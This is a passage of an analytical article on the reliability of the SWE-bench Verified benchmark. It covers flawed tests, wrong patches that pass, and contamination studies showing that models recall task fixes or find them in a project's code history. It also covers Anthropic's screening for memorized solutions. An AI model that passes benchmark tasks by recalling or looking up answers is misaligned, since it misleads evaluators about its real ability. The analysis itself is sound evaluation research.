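OpenAI attributes the 31 successes to contamination. If GPT-5.2 remembered all of those answers, it worked out only 369 of its 400 passes, which is 73.8% of the 500 tasks. That is almost ten points below the ceiling of 83.6%, so flawed tasks can't fully explain the shortfall. If it worked out the 31 answers itself, those tasks were solvable and the ceiling was at least 449/500, or 89.8%. In both cases, OpenAI's explanation is only about half right, because roughly 49 of the 100 failures must have another cause.

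When the podcast's host asked what the real ceiling was, Watkins said it was hard to say, but that models had quite possibly reached it already. According to Latent Space, the creators of the original SWE-bench put the ceiling higher, between 87% and 95%, which would mean 25 to 65 tasks are unsolvable.

### Weaknesses of the audit

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Unfair tests cause some failures, so they should be more common in these tasks than in the rest of the benchmark. The auditors found flaws in 16.4% of the full set of 500 tasks. The true rate could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 362, but o3 usually solved those, so any flaws in them can't have blocked it often.

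OpenAI did not define "consistently". Unless o3 did better in these 64 runs than at its release, the audit must have left out some tasks that o3 sometimes failed. A model that solves all 362 tasks outside the audit in every run scores at least 72.4%, and OpenAI had reported 69.1% for o3 at its release.

By February 2026, o3 was ten months old, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed only about 95 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must have solved at least 43 of the 138. The 138 tasks were therefore not the "remaining failures" that OpenAI had asked about, although Glaese described them on the podcast as problems that no model was solving. An audit of the tasks that models still failed in early 2026 would have answered OpenAI's question more directly.

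A more serious weakness is that the audit had no comparison group. OpenAI could have mixed in tasks that models solve easily, without telling the reviewers which were which. If the reviewers had found faults in 10% of the easy tasks and 59% of the hard ones, the faults would very likely explain many of the failures. If they had found faults in 50% of the easy tasks, most of the faults would be the kind that models can work around.

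Six reviewers per task are likely to find fault with many tasks, even ones that passed an earlier review. The statistical model fitted earlier to the 2024 labels predicts that, for about 42% of the tasks the first three reviewers passed, at least one of six more would object to the tests. OpenAI's second team presumably dismissed some of the objections raised in the audit, but OpenAI did not report how many.

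The audit also doesn't show that the 82 tasks are unsolvable. "Extremely difficult" includes tasks that a good programmer sometimes passes, by choosing the obvious name for a function or handling a case that the issue doesn't mention. If a solver without prior knowledge could pass a quarter of them and all the other tasks, it would score 87.7% on average, which is within the range that the SWE-bench creators gave.

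Outsiders can't settle these points because OpenAI described only a few of the tasks and did not publish its verdict on each. With a list of the 82 tasks, anyone could check the reviewers' judgements or recalculate every model's score on the remaining 418. Ganhotra (2026) makes this criticism in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of manual reviews, the unstated requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks and a separate score for any tasks that are cleaner than the rest.

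### Reactions from the benchmark's creators and critics

According to Latent Space, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had stopped using SWE-bench in its rankings long before OpenAI's announcement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the announcement, argues that SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, has the same kind of flawed tests.

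Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded in April on the technology forum Hacker News. By then a new model had scored well above 83.6%. Press considered the benchmark saturated at that level but thought that developers with lower scores still had room to improve. Press added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that the team was already working on new ones. Another user objected that OpenAI had complained about tests rejecting correct solutions and models remembering the answers, not about saturation, and that a new benchmark with the same problems would be no better.

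A third user pointed out that, at the new score, the model had failed fewer tasks than the audit implied were flawed, so either the audit had overestimated the number of flawed tasks or the model had some kind of help.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%

Brand and Denain used a similar method on a smaller scale to estimate, for Epoch AI, that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. In June 2025 they found 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14, or 35%, to be invalid.

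If that rate held for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. The figure rises to 10% if the rate also held for tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved. Brand and Denain judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound. For example, they counted one task as invalid because the issue reported a problem with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. They thought more lenient criteria would put the rate closer to 5%.

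OpenAI's 16.4% is well above this range because its reviewers judged individual tasks differently. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were flawed, that would be 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, almost exactly Epoch AI's upper figure. OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in 59.4%. The 24-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is too large to be chance. The choice of tasks doesn't explain it either, because Epoch AI's tasks were harder and should have contained more flaws.

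OpenAI's reviewers may have found more flawed tasks because at least six of them checked each task and they could compare the tests with failed solutions. They may also have had a lower threshold for calling a task flawed. Without the task labels, nobody can tell which. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its website, but the same page still gives the estimate of 5 to 10%.

### Wrong fixes that pass

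Weak tests, which let wrong fixes pass, can't explain why scores stopped rising, but they do affect what a score of 80% means.

In an early study, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked by hand the patches that GPT-4 had produced in the SWE-agent scaffold. Of the patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified, 12.5% were incorrect and 9.8% incomplete. GPT-4 had scored 22.4%, so these patches accounted for about five points of its score. The researchers lowered the score to 10.0%, mainly by also excluding tasks whose issue text gave away the solution. Brand and Denain disagree with that exclusion because real bug reports often suggest a fix.

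#### Generating extra tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for weak tests. Its program uses GPT-4o to find where a new test belongs in a project's test files and to write it. The program then runs the new test on the gold patch and on patches that already passed the hidden tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers examine the patches and decide whether the original tests missed something.

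One example is a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to data points. According to the issue, the function should handle missing values in x and y. The original test covers only data with missing values in both. A patch from an IBM system passed that test but crashed when only x had a missing value.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Systems on the leaderboard had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them were wrong.

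They also found a bug in the grader. The grader identifies which tests passed by reading the test log, but it misread test names that spanned multiple lines. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. The bug had caused errors in the lists of required tests for 271 tasks, and fixing it exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two repairs exposed 169 different wrong patches, some of which failed both checks.

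That averages fewer than four patches, or about 0.75 points, for each of the 45 systems on the December 2024 leaderboard. The effect on the ranking was larger because the scores were so close. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, against 54.2% for devlo. The corrections left both at 53.6% and changed 11 of the 45 ranks. These numbers are minimums, because the method can find weak tests only in tasks that at least one system has solved, and GPT-4o will have missed some.

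#### Running all of a project's tests

*UTBoost* appears to have missed most of the wrong patches. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of a project's tests, not just the test files that the grader uses, on the passing patches of three systems. They ignored tests of coding style and tests with unstable results. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one of the remaining tests, which lowered the systems' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

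Both studies examined the same entry, which used the OpenHands scaffold and had scored 53.0%. The entry lost six of its 265 solved tasks to the extra tests from *UTBoost* and the repaired grader, and 19 to the projects' existing tests.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that even the complete set of tests would miss. For each patch, they used a small language model to write tests that the gold patch passes and the model's patch fails, or the reverse. They ran each test 20 times on both patches to make sure the difference was real. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches behave differently from the gold patch.

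Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be incorrect and four to be correct. One of the incorrect patches was for a bug in sympy that occurred only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. Sympy rejected ordinary points on a plane with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the error but also allowed coordinates that really were imaginary.

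The researchers couldn't decide about the other 51 patches because the issue didn't specify the relevant behaviour. Three reviewers had approved these tasks, so these omissions support OpenAI's complaint about unstated requirements.

Extrapolating from the 22 incorrect patches, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If the 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

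These results come from systems of late 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. If the 11% still held for GPT-5.2, about 44 of its 400 passes would be wrong fixes. At most 51 of its failures would be correct solutions that flawed tests rejected. The two kinds of error could therefore nearly cancel out in the total score, even with almost a fifth of the tasks graded incorrectly.

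Adding stricter tests would let fewer wrong solutions pass but could cause more correct ones to fail. Brand and Denain point out that new tests based on the gold patch may reject every solution that differs from it. Someone would have to check each new test for unstated requirements, as *UTBoost* did.

#### Asking the maintainers

A patch can also pass every reasonable test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

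The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their grader scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the grader.

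Many of the rejected patches worked. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, a particular weakness of GPT-5. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of these problems, so the 24 points are not an estimate of how many patches were wrong.

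METR's study is also a small check on OpenAI's claim about narrow tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that the grader had rejected, and found a valid patch for only one task. If the grader often rejected good solutions, the maintainers should have found more. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and they came from models that were weaker than GPT-5.2 and probably made more real mistakes. The maintainers also had higher standards than OpenAI. They rejected almost a third of the human fixes, so they may have rejected some patches that OpenAI's reviewers would have counted as correct.

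## What the models remembered of the tasks

OpenAI first suspected that its models had seen the benchmark in training when GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, 6.2 points of its 80.0% score came from memory.

The true effect could be smaller. If a solver with no memory of the tasks could pass a quarter of the 82 flawed ones, or about 20, memory would account for only about 11 of the 31 passes, which is about two points. The effect could also be larger, since memory may have helped GPT-5.2 with ordinary tasks too.

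### A parameter that the issue never named

OpenAI gives django-14725 as an example. The issue is a request for a way to stop formsets, which are groups of web forms that each edit a database record, from creating new records. Django's developers added a parameter named edit_only, and the hidden tests use that name, although the issue doesn't require it.

In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that Django has an edit_only parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and noted that its copy of the code might be older. It then decided to write the parameter itself, expecting hidden tests to check the new behaviour. Django's release notes for version 4.1, published in August 2022, introduce edit_only as a way to prevent the creation of new objects.

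GPT-5.2 could have known this name without seeing the benchmark or the gold patch. Ordinary Django users read the release notes, and the name had been public for years. In the blog post *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a student describes adding a parameter with the same name for the same purpose. A human developer who knew Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage. To prevent this, an AI company would have to remove both the benchmark and the later documentation of 12 popular projects from its training data.

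### How OpenAI probed three models

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI chose these models to exclude reasoning models and acknowledges that the three probably differ in capability.

For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the gold patch and the hidden tests. It then had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could use earlier answers to adjust its approach, change the instructions and the question, and write the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the other model had revealed and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". If the grade was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in its questions.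 People at OpenAI then reviewed the examples the company published, one for each model.

Gemini 3 Flash gave the most complete answer. GPT-5 gave it only the task ID, django-11099, and asked for the task's text and the gold patch. Gemini returned a close version of the title and the correct fix, including the file, the line numbers and both changed lines. The fix replaces the $ at the end of two patterns for valid usernames with \Z, so a username can no longer end in a line break.

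For GPT-5.2, the example is django-11451. GPT-5 gave it the ID and part of the title, which says that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 responded with a check that stops if either the username or the password is missing, in the same words as the gold patch. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check in the wrong place. In the real fix, Django looks for the username under other labels, such as "email", before checking whether it is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it would reject every login that uses another label.

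Claude Opus 4.5's example is astropy-13236, from the astronomy library astropy. GPT-5 described the change and asked for the location and exact wording of the relevant code and of the comment above it. Opus named the right file and function, and quoted the comment and the four lines below it word for word. But the gold patch deletes these lines, so they were in astropy before the fix, and any model attempting the task can read them when it opens the file. The answer shows that Opus had memorized part of astropy, but not that it had memorized the solution, because GPT-5 had already described the purpose of the change in its question.

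### Exposure, recall and higher scores

OpenAI's argument involves three separate claims: that the models' training data included the tasks or their solutions (exposure), that the models can reproduce the solutions (recall), and that they score higher as a result.

A model may retain nothing from a page it saw once in training. Even if it remembers a task, its score may not be higher, because it might have solved the task anyway. In the task description that Gemini recited, for example, the user who reports the bug also gives the corrected pattern. If that recitation is accurate, a model that receives the issue doesn't need to remember the fix.

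OpenAI's examples show that all three models had seen at least the projects' code, and that Gemini could recite a complete fix. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, so the number could be a handful or in the hundreds.

OpenAI also writes that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but gives no figures. Its probe had graded every task, so OpenAI could have compared each model's success on strongly contaminated tasks and on equally difficult uncontaminated ones. The only published case in which memory visibly helped a model pass is django-14725.

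### How much models can recall

Outside researchers have published rates. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the project. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Tasks | o3 names a correct file | Same, if the issue contains no file path |
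|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest result for other projects, slightly below the figures in its own chart.)

The difference in results between SWE-bench Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks may have little to do with memory, because reviewers selected the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions. The ten-point drop from those other tasks to newer issues is better evidence of exposure, since both groups come from the same projects and neither was selected for clarity. Newer issues may still be harder to trace to the right file if that file was added recently.

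Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan ran a similar test on two Claude models in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025). The models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on two other collections of Python bugs, and six times better at finding the files that the developers had edited. These ratios are so much larger than o3's 76% to 55% that differences between the benchmarks probably explain part of them.

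Liang and colleagues also tested whether the models remembered the fixes. They gave each model the lines of code just before a change and asked it to continue, without showing it the issue. They counted a task as memorized if the model reproduced at least one changed block exactly. The rate ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, because many changes are only a line or two long. The researchers did not run this test on newer tasks to see how often a model guesses right.

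Models that remembered more of the tasks did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4 reproduced code from 31.6% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 from 21.4%, but Anthropic reported almost the same score for both. GPT-4.1 reproduced code from 17.4% and GPT-4o from about 18%, but GPT-4.1 scored 20 points higher when Vals AI ran both in the same scaffold.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people probe the models. The testers revealed each issue to a model one piece at a time, without giving it access to the project, and looked for correct details they had not yet disclosed. Every model tested showed evidence of exposure to more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%. The first figure appears to include tasks where the model named only the right file or function, which it may sometimes have inferred from the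 issue.

All these tests prompt a model to remember, but Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to detect recall while a model was solving tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine tasks five times each, in separate sessions. Song expected a memorized fix to be the same every time and a reasoned one to vary.

Three of the nine tasks were OpenAI's published examples. On the two Django tasks, Opus 4.6 wrote the same patch in all five sessions, in about five seconds and without any analysis, and the patch matched or nearly matched the gold patch. On astropy-13236, it analysed the problem and wrote five different solutions, although Opus 4.5 had been able to quote the old code. On a fourth task, astropy-7606, it wrote almost the same patch each time, but the patch was unlike the gold patch and did not work. Song suspects that the model had memorized someone else's solution.

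The two Django fixes are also very short, and Song chose three of the comparison tasks partly because most systems fail them. A quick, identical answer may therefore mean only that the task was easy. Song reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012), but the test compares the contamination scores of two groups defined by those same scores. If the three tasks Song suspected beforehand are compared with the other six, the same test gives p = 4/84, or 0.048, which is weak evidence from nine tasks.

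### Whether memory raised the scores

To measure the effect on scores, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks a model had probably seen with tasks it probably hadn't, for 123 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

Their program first tests whether a project was in a model's training data. It gives the model the beginnings of code snippets from the project and checks how often the model continues them with rare words that are hard to guess from the context. All 12 projects passed this test for every closed model. The program then checks each project's code as it stood at the end of the model's training period. It marks a task as contaminated if the task's fix was still in the code, and as clean if later changes had removed or replaced the fix.

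Wu and colleagues checked the method on open models whose training data is public. It found 98% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the clean ones.

Only 149 to 174 of the 500 tasks were clean for the leading models of 2025. The top ten entries scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, a relative loss equivalent to about four to eight percentage points. The table shows four of the entries. The last column is recalculated to give the clean tasks the same mix of estimated lengths as the full benchmark.

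| Scaffold and model | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| EPAM, Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The clean tasks are longer. About 14% of them should take an experienced engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Adjusting for length reduces the average loss of the ten entries from 6.4 points to 3.3. Memory may not explain all of the remaining 3.3 points, since a fix that developers later rewrote may have been for a harder problem.

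On tasks of one to four hours, the ten entries scored 20 to 29% lower on the clean tasks than on the full set, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that models rely more on memory when a task is hard. But only 21 to 25 of these tasks were clean. The EPAM entry solved 14 of all 42 tasks and 6 of the 25 clean ones, so two more solved tasks would have nearly closed the gap. The entries were also tested on largely the same tasks, so their similar losses are not independent evidence.

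Exposure to a task often did not help models solve it. All ten entries failed the same 30 contaminated tasks, in 16 cases because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. In one Django task, the fix was a single line in a function that returns a time zone's name, but a model changed a different function that adjusts such names for the database.

Older models lost a much larger share of their score. The best GPT-4 entry scored 22.4% on all tasks and 12.9% on its clean ones, a loss of 42.5%, while the best 2025 entry lost 5.2%. From the first entry to the second, the score rose by 56 points on all tasks and by 62 points on the clean ones. Memory of the fixed code therefore can't explain the benchmark's long rise, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores still reflected real progress. However, their method can't detect exposure through issue discussions, so the models may have seen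 some of the clean tasks before.

Chen and colleagues disguised the projects so that models would not recognise them. Their program rewords the issue and renames the project's own files, classes and functions, so Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also changes the order of code within files and rewrites the code around the bug. The bug and the tests stay the same, and the program translates the finished patch back into the original names before grading.

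All four models scored lower on the disguised projects:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points |

Gemini's score fell the most, possibly because it ran on only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. Of the four ways of disguising the tasks, renaming lowered scores the most, by itself taking 6.0 to 7.4 points off the other three models' scores. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two OpenAI models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

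These losses reflect more than memory of particular tasks. A model that knows Django can go straight to the right folder, as a human Django developer would. On one task, the model took 37 steps in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. The made-up names may also be less informative than the real ones, which would make the code harder to understand even for a model that had never seen it.

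Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 (17.3%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports the view that familiarity had raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, but the sample is small. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks.

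The set-up also gave some models low scores. GPT-5.1 scored 44.6% on the original projects, compared with 69.8% in Vals AI's run with the same scaffold. A model with more time to explore may depend less on familiar names. Neither study tested GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the size of the effect at the plateau is unknown.

### Fixes in the code history

A model can also obtain a fix without remembering it. Each task comes with a copy of the project that includes a record of changes. In some copies, this record contained changes made after the issue, so an agent that searched the history could find the developers' solution. The SWE-bench team had tried to remove these later changes but missed some, and has since corrected the bug. Song deleted the later history before each run, as Epoch AI does.

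Deleting the history doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* says its own protections stop a model from looking up a fix during the test but can't stop it from remembering one.

### Can contamination explain a plateau?

Contamination should raise scores, so it is a strange explanation for why they stopped rising. Suppose a model passes a share m of the tasks from memory and solves a share s of the rest by its own ability. Its score is then

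m + (1 − m) × s.

If m is 18% and s is 75%, the score is 79.5%. If the next model remembers the same share of tasks but s rises to 80%, it scores 83.6%. The gain is 4.1 points instead of 5, because better programming adds nothing on tasks that the model already passes from memory. In this example, contamination makes progress look slower, but the score still rises.

The score would stay flat only if newer models remembered less as they became more able. In the same example, m would have to fall from 18% to zero to keep the score at about 80%. A company could reduce recall by filtering its training data, but there is no evidence of a change that large among the leading models of that winter. The only hint comes from a single task, astropy-13236, which Opus 4.6 worked out afresh after Opus 4.5 had quoted its code.

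By February 2026, no released model had reached the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. The flawed tests OpenAI reported could explain the plateau. Its evidence of contamination was instead a reason to distrust future gains, since a model that remembered the tasks could score above the ceiling. Developers can test such gains by leaving out the tasks a model seems to have memorized. Anthropic later did this for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

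## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview reaches 93.9% and Claude Fable 5 reaches 95%

The plateau ended on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a score of 93.9%. The previous record, Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, had stood for four and a half months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 95%.

The table lists Anthropic's scores from April to July. OpenAI had judged 82 of the tasks flawed, and the last column gives the fewest of these that each model could have passed.

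| Date | Model | Score | Failed tasks | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 62 | 20 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 20 | 62 |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the 93.9% is the average of five runs at maximum reasoning effort. Opus 4.6 averaged 80.8% over 25 runs, also at maximum effort. The 13.1-point gap, about 65 tasks, is far too large to be due to chance.

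Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The restricted access made its score hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, the day after OpenAI announced it was abandoning the benchmark. A stronger model therefore existed for the last six weeks of the plateau, but had no public score.

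Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were generally available but weaker than Mythos Preview. The newsletter post *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* lists 87.6% for Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 states that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). When Fable 5's safeguards detect a sensitive topic such as cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 takes over. If this caused the gap between Fable 5's 95% and Mythos 5's 95.5%, Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6%, handled about 7% of the attempts (0.5 / (95.5 − 88.6)). But both scores are five-run averages, and a gap this small could also be chance.

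Vals AI later confirmed that scores in the mid-90s did not depend on Anthropic's own set-up. It measured 97.0% for Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 96.0% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

### Above the implied ceiling

OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of 83.6%, the score of a model that passes every task except the 82 flawed ones. Mythos Preview failed an average of 30.5 tasks per run. Even if all of those were flawed, it passed the other 51.5 flawed tasks. If only half were flawed, as was probably true of GPT-5.2's failures, it passed about 67 of the 82.

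These totals include flawed tasks that earlier models could already pass. GPT-5.2 had probably passed 31 of them. If Opus 4.6 also passed 31, its 96 failures consisted of 51 flawed tasks and 45 others. Mythos Preview solved about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6. On this assumption, ordinary progress on sound tasks could account for at most 45 of those, or about two-thirds, and at least 20 were tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible.

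The lower estimates of the number of invalid tasks fit the results better, at least until July. Epoch AI's estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks are invalid puts the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Mythos Preview's score is inside that range and Fable 5's is at the top of it. Opus 5's 96.0% is just above it. Opus 5 failed 20 tasks, fewer than the 25 that are invalid by even the lowest estimate. Either a model can pass a few of the "invalid" tasks without having seen the answers, or Opus 5 had seen some answers.

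### The pace over 20 months

The jump also changes the picture of the slowdown. Adding Mythos Preview's log-odds of 2.73 to the earlier series gives:

| Period | Scores | Months | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 33.2% to 74.9% | 12 | 0.15 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 6 | 0.06 |
| February to April 2026 | 80.9% to 93.9% | 2 | 0.65 |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | 74.9% to 93.9% | 8 | 0.21 |
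| August 2024 to April 2026 | 33.2% to 93.9% | 20 | 0.17 |

The log-odds of solving a task rose by an average of 0.17 a month over the 20 months, compared with 0.15 in the first year. The difference is small enough to be chance, since a score near 94% leaves only about 30 failed tasks. But the two-month jump made up for the six slow months before it, and there is no sign of a lasting slowdown.

The April average is lower if only publicly available models are counted. Opus 4.7's 87.6% gives an average of 0.13 over 20 months, slightly below the first year's pace. Fable 5 closed that gap in June, raising the average to 0.17 over 22 months.

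The newsletter post *How good is Mythos?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview's score ten months ahead of the trend on this benchmark and attributes the lead to the length of the plateau. A trend line fitted through a plateau is shallow, so any return to the earlier pace looks like a jump. If the first year's pace of 0.15 had continued, the score in April 2026 would have been about 91%, and Mythos Preview would have been about three months ahead.

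All of these figures assume a maximum score of 100%. The slowdown disappeared in the earlier calculation that assumed a ceiling of 83.5%. If the new scores are genuine, that ceiling was too low, because no model can score above a true ceiling by its own ability.

### Skill, better guesses or memory

A more skilled model could have solved the sound tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. It might also have passed some of the tasks OpenAI classed as flawed, because that category included tasks that were only "extremely difficult", and OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict.

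A model can also get better at guessing what a task leaves out. In the pylint task, for example, the hidden tests require a function named get_annotation, but the task doesn't state that name. A model that studies the project's naming conventions has a fair chance of guessing it. A model that looks for related bugs in a function can also do better on wide tests, because it may fix those bugs too.

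A model can also fail a badly specified task by being thorough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes this happening on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch. On some ambiguous tasks, the model failed the hidden tests because it added input checks or followed the project's conventions more closely than the reference solution did.

The remaining explanation is memory, which *How good is Mythos?* considers likely to have contributed to the Verified score, because 93.9% requires passing more than half of the flawed tasks and because scores had been flat. The flat scores are weak evidence, since the post describes almost no progress for nearly a year, but the record rose by eight points between May and November 2025. The flawed tasks are a better reason for suspicion, although the argument depends on how many are truly impossible, which OpenAI's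 audit did not establish.

Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- OpenAI could publish its list of the 82 tasks, and Anthropic its results on each. If the new passes were mostly on sound tasks, greater skill would be the natural explanation.
- Researchers could collect fixes written after a model's training data ends and keep the ones with narrow tests. The model's success on these would show how often it can guess an unstated name. If it passed 60% of them, guessing could explain most of the passes on the old flawed tasks. If it passed 10%, memory would be the likelier cause.
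- Testers could run the model on disguised copies of the projects, as Chen and colleagues did with weaker models. This would measure the combined effect of remembering the tasks and knowing the projects.
- *How good is Mythos?* suggests asking the model to explain a fix from the issue alone, without the code, or to complete an issue from its first sentence. A correct answer would show recall, though not that recall was necessary to pass.

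A model can also use both memory and skill in a single attempt. Anthropic describes a task on which Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember the original one and reproduced its exact helper functions. The model could evidently solve the problem, but if the hidden tests required those function names, it needed its memory of the original solution to pass.

### Anthropic's screening for memorized fixes

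To test whether memorization explained the jump, Anthropic removed suspect tasks and recalculated the scores. It did this for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

A Claude model, acting as auditor, compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had memorized the fix. Evidence of memorization included copied code that could have been written another way and unusual comments that matched the original. The auditor was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer's solution would have. A separate program flagged patches that repeated much of the gold patch's comment text.

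Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models. If any attempt looked suspect, Anthropic removed that task for all three models. It then repeated the calculation at every auditor threshold from strict to lenient.

At a threshold of 0.7, this filter removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least 9.6 points of its 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained. The lead stayed large at the other thresholds, apart from random swings when fewer than about 30 tasks were left. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, and added that the model also improved on internal tests that were not in any training data.

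The screening found some signs of memorization. As Anthropic relaxed the threshold and put suspect tasks back, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same while the older models' scores fell. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern would appear if Mythos Preview had memorized some hard tasks that the older models couldn't solve.

It could also happen without any memorization, because a correct patch tends to resemble the gold patch more than a failed one does. If only Mythos Preview solves a hard task, the auditor has one more patch that might look copied, and removing the task takes away a success from Mythos Preview alone.

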